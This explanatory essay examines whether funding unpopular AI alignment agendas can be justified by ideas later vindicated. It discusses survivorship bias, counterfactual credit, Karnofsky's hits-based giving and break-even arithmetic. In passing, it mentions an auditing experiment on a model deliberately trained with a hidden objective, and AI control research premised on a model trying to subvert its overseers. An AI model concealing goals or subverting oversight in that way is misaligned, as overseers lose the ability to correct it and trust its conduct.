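# Judging speculative AI alignment funding by its successes: survivorship bias and counterfactual credit

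## The argument from ideas that were later vindicated

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than their overseers. Researchers follow different agendas, and each agenda is a bet on where the difficulty lies. Some work out the mathematics of idealised agents. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, in which they try to infer what a neural network is computing from its internal activity, or on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs.

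An agenda is heterodox if most researchers in the field think it unpromising, or do not consider it at all, when someone funds it. Whether an agenda is heterodox therefore depends on the date and the field. In 2015, alignment as a whole was a minority interest within machine learning, and some agendas were a minority interest within alignment. People can easily mistake evidence that alignment as a whole deserved attention for evidence in favor of an unpopular agenda within it.

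A few ideas that were marginal when donors first funded them are now ordinary practice in machine learning. Supporters of speculative work sometimes cite these cases as a reason to fund other agendas that look just as unpromising today. The inference may be sound, but it depends on several claims that these cases alone do not establish.

### Who has paid for the work

Private donors paid for most of the early work. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and said in the announcement that from 2015 it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" (Coefficient Giving, 2025). That may well be true, but it is a funder's account of its own effect, and the funder gave no estimate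 of what others would have done without it. The sums have since grown a great deal. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The fund gave $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026.

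The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller but is more relevant to obscure ideas. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Until 2024 the fund gave away roughly $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, some of them to individuals without institutional backing. It closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers recalled that few others were making grants in AI safety when it started. EA Funds announced the successor in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, promising money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". This is close to what philanthropists call hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably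 fail in the hope that a few very large successes will justify the total spending.

Governments were late to fund alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute now runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and others. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. Someone with an odd idea in 2026 can apply to many more funders than they could have in 2017.

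### What Matthews concluded from having been wrong

Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, argues openly and with some care from a track record, so his post is a good test of how far such reasoning goes. In 2015, as a journalist, he went to an effective altruism conference where most conversations were about AI risk. He feared that a movement able to help poor people and farm animals was getting lost in speculation about a technology that did not exist, and he said so in an article for Vox. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. The people he had talked to included Chris Olah, who more or less founded mechanistic interpretability and then co-founded the AI company Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who is responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving,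 which he discloses.

Matthews had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be reacting to it. He now thinks those institutions predict less well than he had supposed, or have less reason to try. He has also tried to correct for his distaste for anything that resembled futurism. Above all, he has come to put much more trust in the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers over a decade ago. He supports this with more recent forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts from that community, predicted what AI would do in 2025 and came very close, erring mostly by underestimating company revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a much-discussed report in 2024, projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says it is on course to reach $650–700 billion.

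Matthews draws a more modest conclusion than the title might suggest. He is now more willing to listen to people in this community, but he calls his trust a blunt heuristic and says that its members disagree about a great deal. He does not think his mistake in 2015 was failing to adopt their exact view of the danger, since they did not share one, and Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to full-time safety work. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, though he would once have dismissed them outright.

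He never says that an agenda deserves money because it is unpopular, or that any particular agenda deserves it. The bets he admires are career choices, and he doesn't discuss grants. Most of his evidence is about how fast AI would advance and how much it would matter. Someone can be very good at predicting those things without having special insight into which technical method will make AI safe. Olah, Askell and Shlegeris took up quite different work, so a funder who trusted all three would still have to choose which work to fund.

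Matthews himself cites the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as a case where this style of speculation went badly. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls reviewing predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, in 2022 and finding them generally wrong in both result and reasoning. These failures do not refute Matthews, whose claim is about a particular set of people rather than futurists in general. But whether "the people with wild ideas were right" depends heavily on which people are chosen, and they are usually chosen after it is known who was right.

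### The reply that companies would have done it anyway

Matthews also published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, on 15 April 2026, where one commenter made the objection that matters most for funding. He said he was an outsider who didn't know what the AI safety community does, but he saw no clear evidence that it had changed the trajectory of AI for the better, and he thought things might have gone much the same way without it. He argued that AI companies had their own reasons to pay for interpretability, because customers do not want a black box, and that anyone selling a reliable product would want to measure and check rogue behaviour, as Redwood does. He added that the idea of dangerous superintelligent machines had been in the cinema since *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

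One person replied that interpretability works, and cited an experiment in which auditors looked for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model and hidden. Teams with access to the model's internals and training data could use interpretability tools, while a team that could only query the model failed to find the objective. The sceptic thought the set-up was artificial. A third participant pointed out that the discussion had partly drifted off the subject, because whether the tools work is a separate question from whether the safety community sped up their development.

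The same defender of interpretability then gave a more relevant answer, comparing recent citations of companies' interpretability papers with an outside rating of how seriously each company takes safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI far ahead of the rest. If commercial motives were enough to produce this research, companies with similar products should do similar amounts of it, and they do not seem to. The counts came from a quick search that the person who ran it did not defend in detail, and companies differ in many ways besides their attitude to safety. Still, the answer compared companies with more and less of the supposed cause, concern for safety, and little else in the thread does that.

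Another commenter listed what the movement had built (better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators, training programmes) and added that even work that would have happened eventually is worth having earlier. A reader objected that the sceptic had already declined to count such intermediate steps as benefits, and that the list did not address what would have happened without the movement. The commenter largely accepted this. He suspected that Redwood's work on AI control, which aims to make a model safe to use even if it is trying to subvert its overseers, would prove hard to explain without the movement, but nobody in the thread had looked into it. Someone else thought the sceptic had missed a stronger criticism, that early safety thinkers may have started the race between AI companies sooner and made it more intense, for instance by helping to get OpenAI founded, though he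 had not checked that history.

The sceptic did not establish his case. Companies have a motive to do something now, but that does not show they would have done it in 2018, or done it as well. Still, anyone who cites the history as a reason to spend money has the burden of proof, and those who answered him mostly listed achievements, although he had asked what caused them.

### The argument in premises

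One reader did take the step that Matthews had avoided. He argued that the same trust should now go to people who say that the welfare of AI systems deserves serious attention, even though this sounds as implausible today as the importance of AI sounded in 2015. Replace "trust" with "money" and the result is the funding argument, which in full goes like this:

1. Some alignment ideas that were marginal when funders first backed them later became part of mainstream machine learning.
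2. Early funding caused this.
3. Today's marginal ideas resemble those earlier ones.
4. Therefore funders should back today's marginal ideas.

The success rate can't be calculated from the successes alone. It is the number of successes divided by the number of ideas that funders backed, including those that failed or left no trace. If ten ideas were adopted, the rate would be 50% with ten failures and about 1% with a thousand. Judging the whole group by the members that lasted is survivorship bias. Matthews's recollections show how innocently this happens. He says he does not remember everyone he met at the conference, and the three conversations he recounts were all with people who became prominent.

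The forum sceptic questioned the claim that funding caused the adoption. He was asking for the counterfactual impact of the early work, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, idea or grant. Often this impact is only acceleration, the time by which someone brought forward a result that was coming anyway. A common reason to suspect this is multiple discovery, when two or more groups reach the same result independently. A grant's additionality is the part of the funded work that would not have been done without that funder. It can be close to zero even where the research was indispensable, if another donor would have paid for it. When several funders, researchers and adopters were all needed, each can truthfully say that nothing would have happened without them, so the credit they claim adds up to more than the whole. The Shapley value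 is one rule for dividing that credit. It averages each party's added value over every order in which the parties could have joined.

It is harder to establish that today's neglected ideas resemble the ones that succeeded. If the only similarity is that most researchers ignore them, they resemble the failures just as much. When few people worked on alignment, an idea could be marginal simply because nobody had got round to it. Now that there are many more researchers and funders, it is more likely that competent people have considered and rejected an idea that is still marginal. Good ideas may still be overlooked, though. The manager who explained the closing of the Long-Term Future Fund thinks that grantmakers rarely know an area deeply enough to form conviction about neglected or "low status" ideas. But the same manager attributes the fund's record mostly to particular people's judgement,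 and for that reason did not want a new team to inherit the name. If the fund's reputation should not pass to a new team within the same organisation, there is even less reason for it to pass to an unrelated agenda just because that agenda is unpopular.

Even with all three premises granted, the conclusion does not follow without some account of costs and alternatives. Write *p* for the chance that an idea succeeds, *c* for the share of the resulting value that would not have come about without the grant, *V* for that value, and *k* for the good that the same money would do elsewhere. Roughly, the grant is worth making if

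*p* × *c* × *V* > *k*.

This is crude, and it leaves out what failed projects give, such as a trained researcher or a dead end that others can now avoid. It does show that speculative funding can be worthwhile even when *p* and *c* are both small, if *V* is enormous, but *V* can also be negative. A success story adds little to this case, because it mainly shows that *p* was once above zero.

### Adopted, correct, beneficial

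People who call an idea vindicated may mean that mainstream researchers adopted it, that it was correct, or that it did good. Here, a vindicated idea is one that was marginal when proposed and that mainstream researchers later adopted. Adoption is easier to observe than correctness or benefit, but it doesn't prove either.

Suppose a donor funds an obscure method of detecting from a model's internal activity whether it is lying. Companies adopt it because a clean result reassures their customers. Years later, someone shows that the method performs no better than chance, and that several firms had relied on it to release unsafe systems that did harm. A year before that finding, the grant would have looked like a success on a list of speculative grants that went mainstream.

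Being right doesn't guarantee doing good either. The blogger henryaj makes this argument in reply to Matthews in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. He writes that people in the movement helped invent RLHF as an alignment technique, and that it became essential to making language models useful. A small group of them also worked out early that models improve predictably with scale, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. In his view, they helped build the thing they feared by being right about AI. He admits that all of this might have happened anyway. That possibility weakens his charge exactly as much as it would weaken a claim to credit, since a funder who takes credit for making RLHF arrive sooner has to accept some responsibility for whatever else arrived sooner with it.

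A correct idea can also fail to catch on because nobody funded it or because the people who might have used it were focused on other work. Such ideas are missing from every list of successes, and they are the ones that defenders of heterodox funding have most reason to worry about.

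## What a list of successes can and cannot show

Survivorship bias comes from selection on the outcome, which means that how a case turned out affects whether an observer sees it. This is a different problem from having too few cases. If a fire destroys half of a foundation's files at random, the remaining half gives a rougher estimate of how its grants did, but not one that tends to be too high. If the staff keep only the files of projects they are proud of, the estimate does tend to be too high, and collecting more files selected the same way doesn't correct it.

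The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic. Write *m* for the share of cases that are missing from view. Then

average of visible cases − average of all cases = *m* × (average of visible cases − average of missing cases).

Survivorship bias is zero if no cases are missing, or if the missing cases did as well as the visible ones. It is large when most cases are missing and those cases did badly. A list of successes is close to the worst case because it leaves out every failure.

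### The planes that came back

The usual illustration of survivorship bias is a story about bombers in the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers wanted to add armour where returning planes had the most bullet holes, and the statistician Abraham Wald told them to add it where there were few, because planes hit in those places had not come back. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found only partial support for this version. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and make no recommendation about armour. The best evidence for the story is a later note by his colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald worked out how to estimate which parts were really vulnerable.

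What Wald actually wrote is more useful here than the legend. His memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), assume that the analyst knows how many planes set out as well as how many returned. In one hypothetical example 400 planes leave and 359 come back, with 202 hits among them. Wald assumed that earlier hits do not weaken a plane, and calculated from the numbers returning with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on that a plane has an 85% chance of surviving any single hit. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's surface, and he took that as their share of all hits, but they account for only 19.3% of the hits on planes that returned. So

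chance of surviving an engine hit = (0.193 ÷ 0.269) × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

A hit on the engines brings the plane down 39% of the time. On the returning planes, the fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, but a hit on the fuselage brings the plane down only 5% of the time.

Wald's calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, and it carries over to grants with only the words changed:

P(success, given heterodox) = [P(heterodox, given success) ÷ P(heterodox)] × P(success).

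A list of successes supplies only the first of the three terms on the right. Suppose that 60% of the alignment ideas that went mainstream were heterodox when donors first funded them. The same list could result whether heterodox ideas did worse than average, which would be true if they made up 80% of all the ideas donors backed, or succeeded at three times the average rate, which would be true if they made up only 20%.

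Wald also pointed out that damage to the returning planes does not by itself show where planes are vulnerable. If all the hits on those planes are in one area, the enemy may never have hit the other area, or every plane hit there may have gone down. To tell which, he needed outside information, such as the known dispersion of the guns or a trial with dummy bullets. The same problem arises when no success on a list came from, say, the mathematics of idealised agents. Funders may have paid for hardly any such work, or for a great deal of it that never caught on, and reading more about the successes won't show which.

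### What happened when researchers counted closed funds

Wald's numbers were made up for illustration, but researchers in finance have measured the bias in real data. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares, tend to close or merge into other funds when they do badly. Some commercial databases then drop them, so an average of the funds still listed covers only the survivors.

Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided this by following each fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors had received. *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001) gives more of their numbers. Of 188 larger American share funds, 42 had merged into others by the end of 1993. The average alpha, a yearly return adjusted for the risks a fund took, was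 −0.13% for the survivors and −2.88% for the funds that disappeared. An investor who saw only the survivors would have thought that the managers had roughly kept pace with the market.

Elton and his colleagues put the bias at 0.9 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.4 to 1 point depending on how many years the sample covers. Fund managers' true average is usually a little below zero, so a bias of this size can make a below-average group look skilled. More recent data give a similar figure. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the investment firm Dimensional, reports a median alpha of −0.84% a year among surviving American share funds from 1991 to 2020, against −1.44% when closed funds are included.

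The 2001 paper mainly examined a database with the words "Survivor Bias Free" in its title. The database listed funds that no longer existed, but it had no monthly returns for 51 of the funds with less than $15 million in assets, and 50 of those 51 had merged or closed. Assuming that small funds performed about the same as larger ones with the same fate, Elton and colleagues estimated that a researcher using the monthly data would still overstate the average return by 0.36 percentage points a year. Small funds were also much more likely to disappear, with 83 of 154 gone by 1993. Small research grants may well follow the same pattern. Even a funder that publishes every grant it has made may have no record of what became of the ones that failed.

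Survivorship bias grows as the sample covers more years. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, collected 2,071 funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared. Those 725 had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The bias was only 0.07% a year in one-year samples, but about 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years. Carhart and colleagues attribute this growth to how funds close. If one bad year were enough to close a fund, the yearly bias would be the same however long the sample. But funds seem to close after several poor years, so the survivors in a longer sample have had to avoid more of these poor stretches.

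These biases are modest because most funds survive. In the 1976 group, *m* was about 22%. If one funded idea in fifty is ever widely adopted, a list of adopted ideas has an *m* of 98%, and the gap between the visible and missing cases is as wide as possible. The fund studies are good evidence that experienced researchers can make this error with data in front of them, but they don't show how large the error is in alignment, where it could be far larger.

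Missing failures also distort comparisons among the cases that remain. Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that survivors can appear to have repeatable skill when none of them has any. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, reran that simulation 5,000 times. Each run began with 600 funds of equal skill but unequal risk, and removed the worst 10% every year, which left 393 after four years. Among the survivors, the better-performing half in one year tended to do better again the next. Risky funds have more extreme years, both good and bad, and those with very bad years tend to be removed. The risky funds that remain have therefore mostly had good years, so they often rank near the top repeatedly.

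So a reader has reason to be a little wary of a funder or researcher whose reputation rests on having been right several times, if those who were right once and then wrong have dropped out of sight. But it would be a mistake to treat all apparent skill as an illusion. When Hendricks and his colleagues sorted the simulated funds into eight groups, the worst group did better the next year than the groups just above it. Real funds showed an almost steady rise from worst to best, which Hendricks and his colleagues took as a sign of real persistence over short periods. Carpenter and Lynch (1999), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, found that if a single bad period is enough to close a fund, the false persistence this creates is always smaller than the persistence reported in studies of real funds. Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out the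 dead funds weakened the evidence of persistence in their data. This can happen when funds close only after a run of poor years, because a survivor that had one bad year must have had better years around it, so survivors' results look erratic.

Leaving out failures inflates the average result, but its effect on comparisons depends on how the failures disappear. Nobody has worked out how this happens for research agendas, so even the direction of some errors is hard to know.

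### Two funders with the same list

Suppose that two funders both give grants of $100,000, and that a grant either succeeds or does not.

| | Grants | Hit rate | Expected successes | Total spending | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective funder | 50 | 10% | 5 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Prolific funder | 250 | 2% | 5 | $25 million | $5 million |

Two funders' pages about their successes can look much the same even if one funder made many more grants and paid five times as much for each success listed.

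Bayes' rule shows how much such a page should change anyone's mind. The odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a donor reads a list of five successes without knowing which of the two funders wrote it. If each grant succeeds or fails independently, the selective funder has an 18.5% chance of exactly five successes and the prolific funder has a 17.7% chance, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.04. A donor who initially thought either funder was equally likely to have written the list should now give the selective funder a probability of 51%.

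Longer lists are no better as evidence. Ten successes would favour the *prolific* funder, by about 1.16 to 1, because its total varies slightly more by chance. If the funder chose five good examples and may have had others, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.01.

Suppose the donor learns how many grants the funder made in total, and wants to know whether its hit rate is nearer 10% or 2%. Five successes out of 50 grants are about 68 times as probable at a rate of 10% as at 2%. Five out of 250 are several hundred thousand times as probable at 2% as at 10%. The stories of the five successes could be identical in both cases, so nearly all of the evidence about the rate comes from the number of grants.

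Even when the total number of grants is known, five successes give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 22% for five successes in 50 grants, and from under 1% to a little under 5% for five in 250. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because the calculation treats the grants as independent. Ideas in one field can succeed together, for example because the field attracts more researchers, and five ideas that succeeded for the same reason are weaker evidence of a funder's judgement than five that succeeded for separate reasons.

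The prolific funder could still be the better place to give money, for example if its successes did ten times as much good. But a donor who had only the two lists could not tell that those successes had to make up for a fivefold difference in cost.

### Why risky practices look good

The mutual fund studies mostly measure how good the average fund is. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) examines what people conclude about the *methods* of the organisations they see. Denrell pointed out that managers look for lessons in other firms, but mostly see the firms that did not fail. His models showed that a practice that makes results more variable can therefore seem to improve performance even if it has no effect on the average, or lowers it.

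An invented example shows how accurate observations of successes can lead to bad advice. A hundred firms use a cautious method and each earns 5. Another hundred use a risky method, with which half earn 20 and half lose 20, so their average is zero. The firms that lose 20 go out of business. A visitor who arrives afterwards finds a hundred cautious firms earning 5 and fifty risky ones earning 20, and writes a book recommending the risky method, even though it earned less on average.

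Hendricks and colleagues proved a version of this result for funds that does not depend on the numbers in the example. If two groups have the same average and their results follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, but one group's results vary more, then removing everything below a given cut-off leaves the more variable group with the higher average. In Denrell's setting, the group using the risky practice is the more variable one.

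The practices that people admire in the founders of successful research fields are often ones that can lead to either great success or failure. Someone who works for ten years on one unpopular idea and ignores the critics may found a field or produce almost nothing that anyone remembers, while someone who steadily improves accepted methods leaves a few modest papers whether things go well or badly. An observer will therefore find stubborn people heavily over-represented among the famous and will find few of the stubborn people who were wrong. A funder may be right to look for applicants who disregard the consensus, but the biographies of those who succeeded are poor evidence for this, since the same disregard may be just as common among those who failed.

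Survivorship bias is weaker where failures stay visible. When a researcher publishes an account of why an agenda did not work, others can take that failure into account when judging whether such agendas tend to work. How much this helps depends on how many researchers publish such accounts and whether anyone reads them when drawing lessons from the field's history.

### The person who called it

A related problem affects the kind of credit Matthews gave to the people who foresaw the importance of AI. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgement. They reasoned that extreme outcomes are rare and the evidence for them beforehand is usually weak. A careful forecaster will discount weak evidence, stay close to the usual outcome, and miss most of the extremes. A forecaster who overreacts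 to weak evidence will predict extremes often and will sometimes be right.

If five of a hundred outcomes are extreme, a careful forecaster who never predicts an extreme gets 95 right and catches none of the five. A bold forecaster who predicts thirty extremes might catch three of the five, raise 27 false alarms, and get 71 right overall. A list of people who predicted the big changes will include the bold forecaster and leave out the careful one.

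Denrell and Fang derived the result from a formal model and checked it in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts. The forecasts came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economists, from July 2002 to July 2005. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and compared each economist's accuracy on those outcomes with their accuracy across all outcomes. Economists who did better on the extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, who also had the highest proportion of them, had by far the worst overall record.

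The result covers only a short period and one profession, and it does not mean that everyone who correctly predicts an extreme outcome has bad judgement. If some people have much better information than others, they will correctly predict more extreme outcomes and also be more accurate in general. A full record of their forecasts can distinguish them from people who make wild predictions all the time, but a single correct prediction can't.

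Some of Matthews's evidence passes this test better than the rest. Cotra and Wildeford's forecasts for 2025 covered several quantities, so a reader can count the misses. Misses are harder to count for the people Matthews met in 2015 who turned out to have chosen important careers. To judge them, a reader would want to know what else they believed at the time.

Funders also have a reason to care less about average accuracy than economists do. An economist who raises 27 false alarms misleads clients 27 times, whereas a funder who backs 27 failures loses 27 grants and may be content if the other three were valuable enough. So Denrell and Fang's result doesn't prove that funders should avoid bold judges, but it does mean that a funder who hires someone for one famous correct prediction should expect and budget for many failures.

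### What a list is good for

A list of vindicated ideas refutes the claim that marginal alignment ideas never enter the mainstream, because one counterexample is enough, however many other ideas failed. Few sceptics would make that claim, but a list can also be evidence against the view that the chance is tiny, provided there is a rough upper limit on how many ideas funders tried. If five succeeded and funders cannot have backed more than 2,000, then at least 0.25% succeeded. Someone who had put the chance at one in 10,000 would have expected at most 0.2 successes, and ought to reconsider. An upper limit is much easier to get than an exact count, but it gives only a minimum success rate, which will be low if the limit is set high.

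Successful cases can also show how an idea comes into use. A careful historian can find out who first tried the idea outside the group that proposed it, what result changed their minds, and whether they wanted it for the reasons its inventors had in mind. These are facts about particular events, so they remain true however many failures the list leaves out. Generalising from them is harder. If every adopted idea had an early supporter inside a large AI company, a funder might reasonably guess that such supporters matter, but checking the guess would require finding out how many of the forgotten ideas had them too.

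To calculate a success rate, an evaluator needs the total number of grants, and the method that Elton and colleagues used for funds would suit grants quite well. The evaluator would take every grant that a funder made in a given year and find out what became of each one. If a project stopped because a company hired the researcher and carried on the work, the evaluator would follow the work into the company, much as Elton and colleagues used the terms of a merger to keep following a merged fund. The evaluator should define success the same way for every grant, and should settle both the definition and the year before looking at the results. Otherwise, they will be tempted to pick a year that contains a famous grant.

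## Whether rare large successes can pay for the failures

The best reply to the survivorship objection is that a funder whose grants nearly all fail can still do more good than one whose grants nearly all succeed. A defender of speculative funding can concede that the famous successes came with hundreds of forgotten failures, but argue that the failures cost little and the successes were enormous.

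Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, set out this view in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy. He compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he thought them equally promising. He was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He called this hits-based giving and suspected that much of the best philanthropy works this way.

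Karnofsky argued that philanthropists have less money than governments but need neither votes nor profits, so they can wait decades for a result or back an idea that is hard to explain to the public. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few very profitable investments pay for many losses. He also cited past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation invested in the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, a large increase in harvests in developing countries that people often credit with saving over a billion lives. By the writer Jonathan Eig's account, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky thought that a donor with one such project and many failures would probably still have done very well per dollar.

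He concluded that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts. He accepted that such a funder will often look overconfident and underinformed, and may actually be both. He suggested ways to tell boldness from arrogance, such as whether the funder admits its doubts and works hard to understand the case against its ideas. But a donor who gives up the usual checks can judge a funder by little except its results, so it matters a great deal how those results are counted.

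### How Karnofsky chose his examples

Karnofsky raised the survivorship problem himself in a footnote. He granted there might be some bias, but said his examples did not come from a huge space of possibilities. Before their gifts, each of these donors would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue.

This is the right kind of answer, since it tries to put an upper limit on the number of attempts. But he limits the number of donors, not grants, and a foundation the size of Rockefeller makes a great many grants. He also drew up his short lists only for issues where someone had a large success. Every issue on which philanthropists spent money and achieved nothing also had a short list of prominent donors, and he did not estimate how many such issues there were.

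Karnofsky had seen this difficulty four years earlier, in *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012). His main source on the history of philanthropy was *Casebook for The Foundation* (Fleishman, Kohler and Schindler, 2007), a collection of 100 short studies of "extraordinary foundation impact". According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, all 100 concern successful or promising programmes, though Fleishman's companion book discusses some failures in less detail. Karnofsky called the collection the best resource he had found, but thought the lack of failure stories severely limited its usefulness. He asked how many failures each foundation had had alongside its successes, but did not blame the compilers for leaving this out, since foundations publish very little about whether their work succeeds. He also thought the collection was too quick to give foundations credit. For instance, it implied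 that Rockefeller's studies of population had slowed population growth, for which he saw better explanations.

Peter Hurford found hits-based giving plausible, but in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* he asked whether its success stories reflected survivorship bias. He worried that a funder with poor judgement would in effect be giving at random, and that the average project might do less good than the best poverty charities. He proposed taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and dividing the good done by their biggest hits by all the money they had spent. That total would have included spending on failures, so no one would have had to trace them one by one. Hurford offered $1,500 for the work, then $2,000, but in August 2017 he reported that it was not feasible. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist typically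 began after 2000.

Hurford thought that campaigns for cage-free eggs might count as a hit for Open Philanthropy. By his figures, they had received about $7.2 million of the $58.1 million it had granted outside GiveWell's recommended charities. If the rest of that money achieved nothing, the campaigns would have had to do about eight times as much good per dollar as the recommended charities for the $58.1 million to do as much good as it would have done there. That is a demanding standard, but a single large success could meet it.

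The current version of the argument, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, adds the polio vaccine to the historical examples and repeats the claim that one such success could make up for many failures, but omits the footnote about survivorship. It discusses the funder's own disappointments more openly, including gene-drive research that has not yet saved lives from malaria and advocacy for pandemic preparedness that failed to secure most of the proposed funding. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and considers this a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases.

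### The break-even condition

A grant is worth making, on average, if

*p* × *k* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* and *V* are the chance and the value of success, as in the rougher inequality given earlier, while *k* now stands for the share of that value due to the grant and *c* for the grant's cost.

Suppose a $100,000 grant has a 2% chance of success, the prolific funder's hit rate in the earlier example. If none of the value would have existed without the grant, *k* is 1 and *V* must exceed $100,000 ÷ 0.02, or $5 million. If nine-tenths of it would have existed anyway, *k* is 0.1 and *V* must exceed $50 million.

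| Chance of success | *V* needed if *k* = 1 | *V* needed if *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $10 million |
| 2% | $5 million | $50 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $1 billion |

So a low hit rate is not a fault in itself. Even $1 billion may seem a low value for an idea that helps prevent a catastrophe. But when *V* is large enough, the condition no longer helps a funder choose between proposals. If solving alignment is worth $1 trillion, a $100,000 grant breaks even with a one in ten million chance of success, and nobody can tell a proposal with that chance from one with a chance a hundred times smaller.

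Funders can avoid this problem by comparing the grant with other uses of the same money. When two agendas aim at the same problem, the value of solving it is the same for both, so the better grant is the one with the higher *p* × *k* per dollar. The argument from large hits therefore gives no reason to prefer an unpopular agenda to a popular one, though it may justify spending money on alignment when most of that money will achieve nothing.

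Karnofsky's advice about other funders implies that *k* is often low when *p* is high, and vice versa. He wrote that when a grant looks like a natural fit for another funder, making it may only cause the work to happen a little sooner, or the other funder may have turned it down for good reasons. An idea that many people find promising may have a high *p* but a low *k*, because someone else would probably have funded it, while an idea that nobody else would fund may have a *k* close to 1 but a tiny *p*. A funder who takes *p* from the ideas that caught on and *k* from the ideas that everyone else ignored will get an answer that is much too high.

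### Why a few hits say little about the average

Suppose that each grant costs $100,000 and has a 1% chance of producing $20 million of value, all of it due to the grant. The average return is twice the cost, so this is a good strategy. But a funder who makes 100 such grants has a 37% chance of no hits, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Of three funders who follow this strategy equally well, one could easily report wasting its $10 million, another doubling it and the third quadrupling it.

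The uncertainty shrinks slowly as the number of grants grows, because the precision depends mainly on the number of hits and only one grant in a hundred is a hit. The funder would need about 9,900 grants to estimate the average return with a relative standard error of 10%.

The problem is worse if hits vary in size. Suppose that 90% of hits are worth $10 million, 9% are worth $100 million and 1% are worth $1 billion. The average hit is then worth $28 million. A funder with ten hits has a 90% chance of having none of the billion-dollar ones, in which case its hits will be worth about $18 million on average. If it does have one, its average will be at least $109 million, almost four times the true figure. Most funders in this position will therefore underestimate what their strategy is worth, while a lucky few, whom people are more likely to hear about, will greatly overestimate it.

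Critics of speculative funding should be careful about citing a run of failures. A hundred grants without a success are only about 2.7 times as probable under a strategy that never works as under one that works 1% of the time. But the defence that a success may still be coming gets weaker as the failures accumulate, and after 500 grants without one, the ratio is about 150 to 1. A funder could decide before starting how many failures would change its mind.

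A funder can also test its judgement on outcomes that are more common than hits. Coefficient Giving says that its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. A funder can use such records to check how well it estimates *p* for results it expects within a few years, but not whether it is right about *V*, which accounts for most of the expected value.

### When a grant does harm

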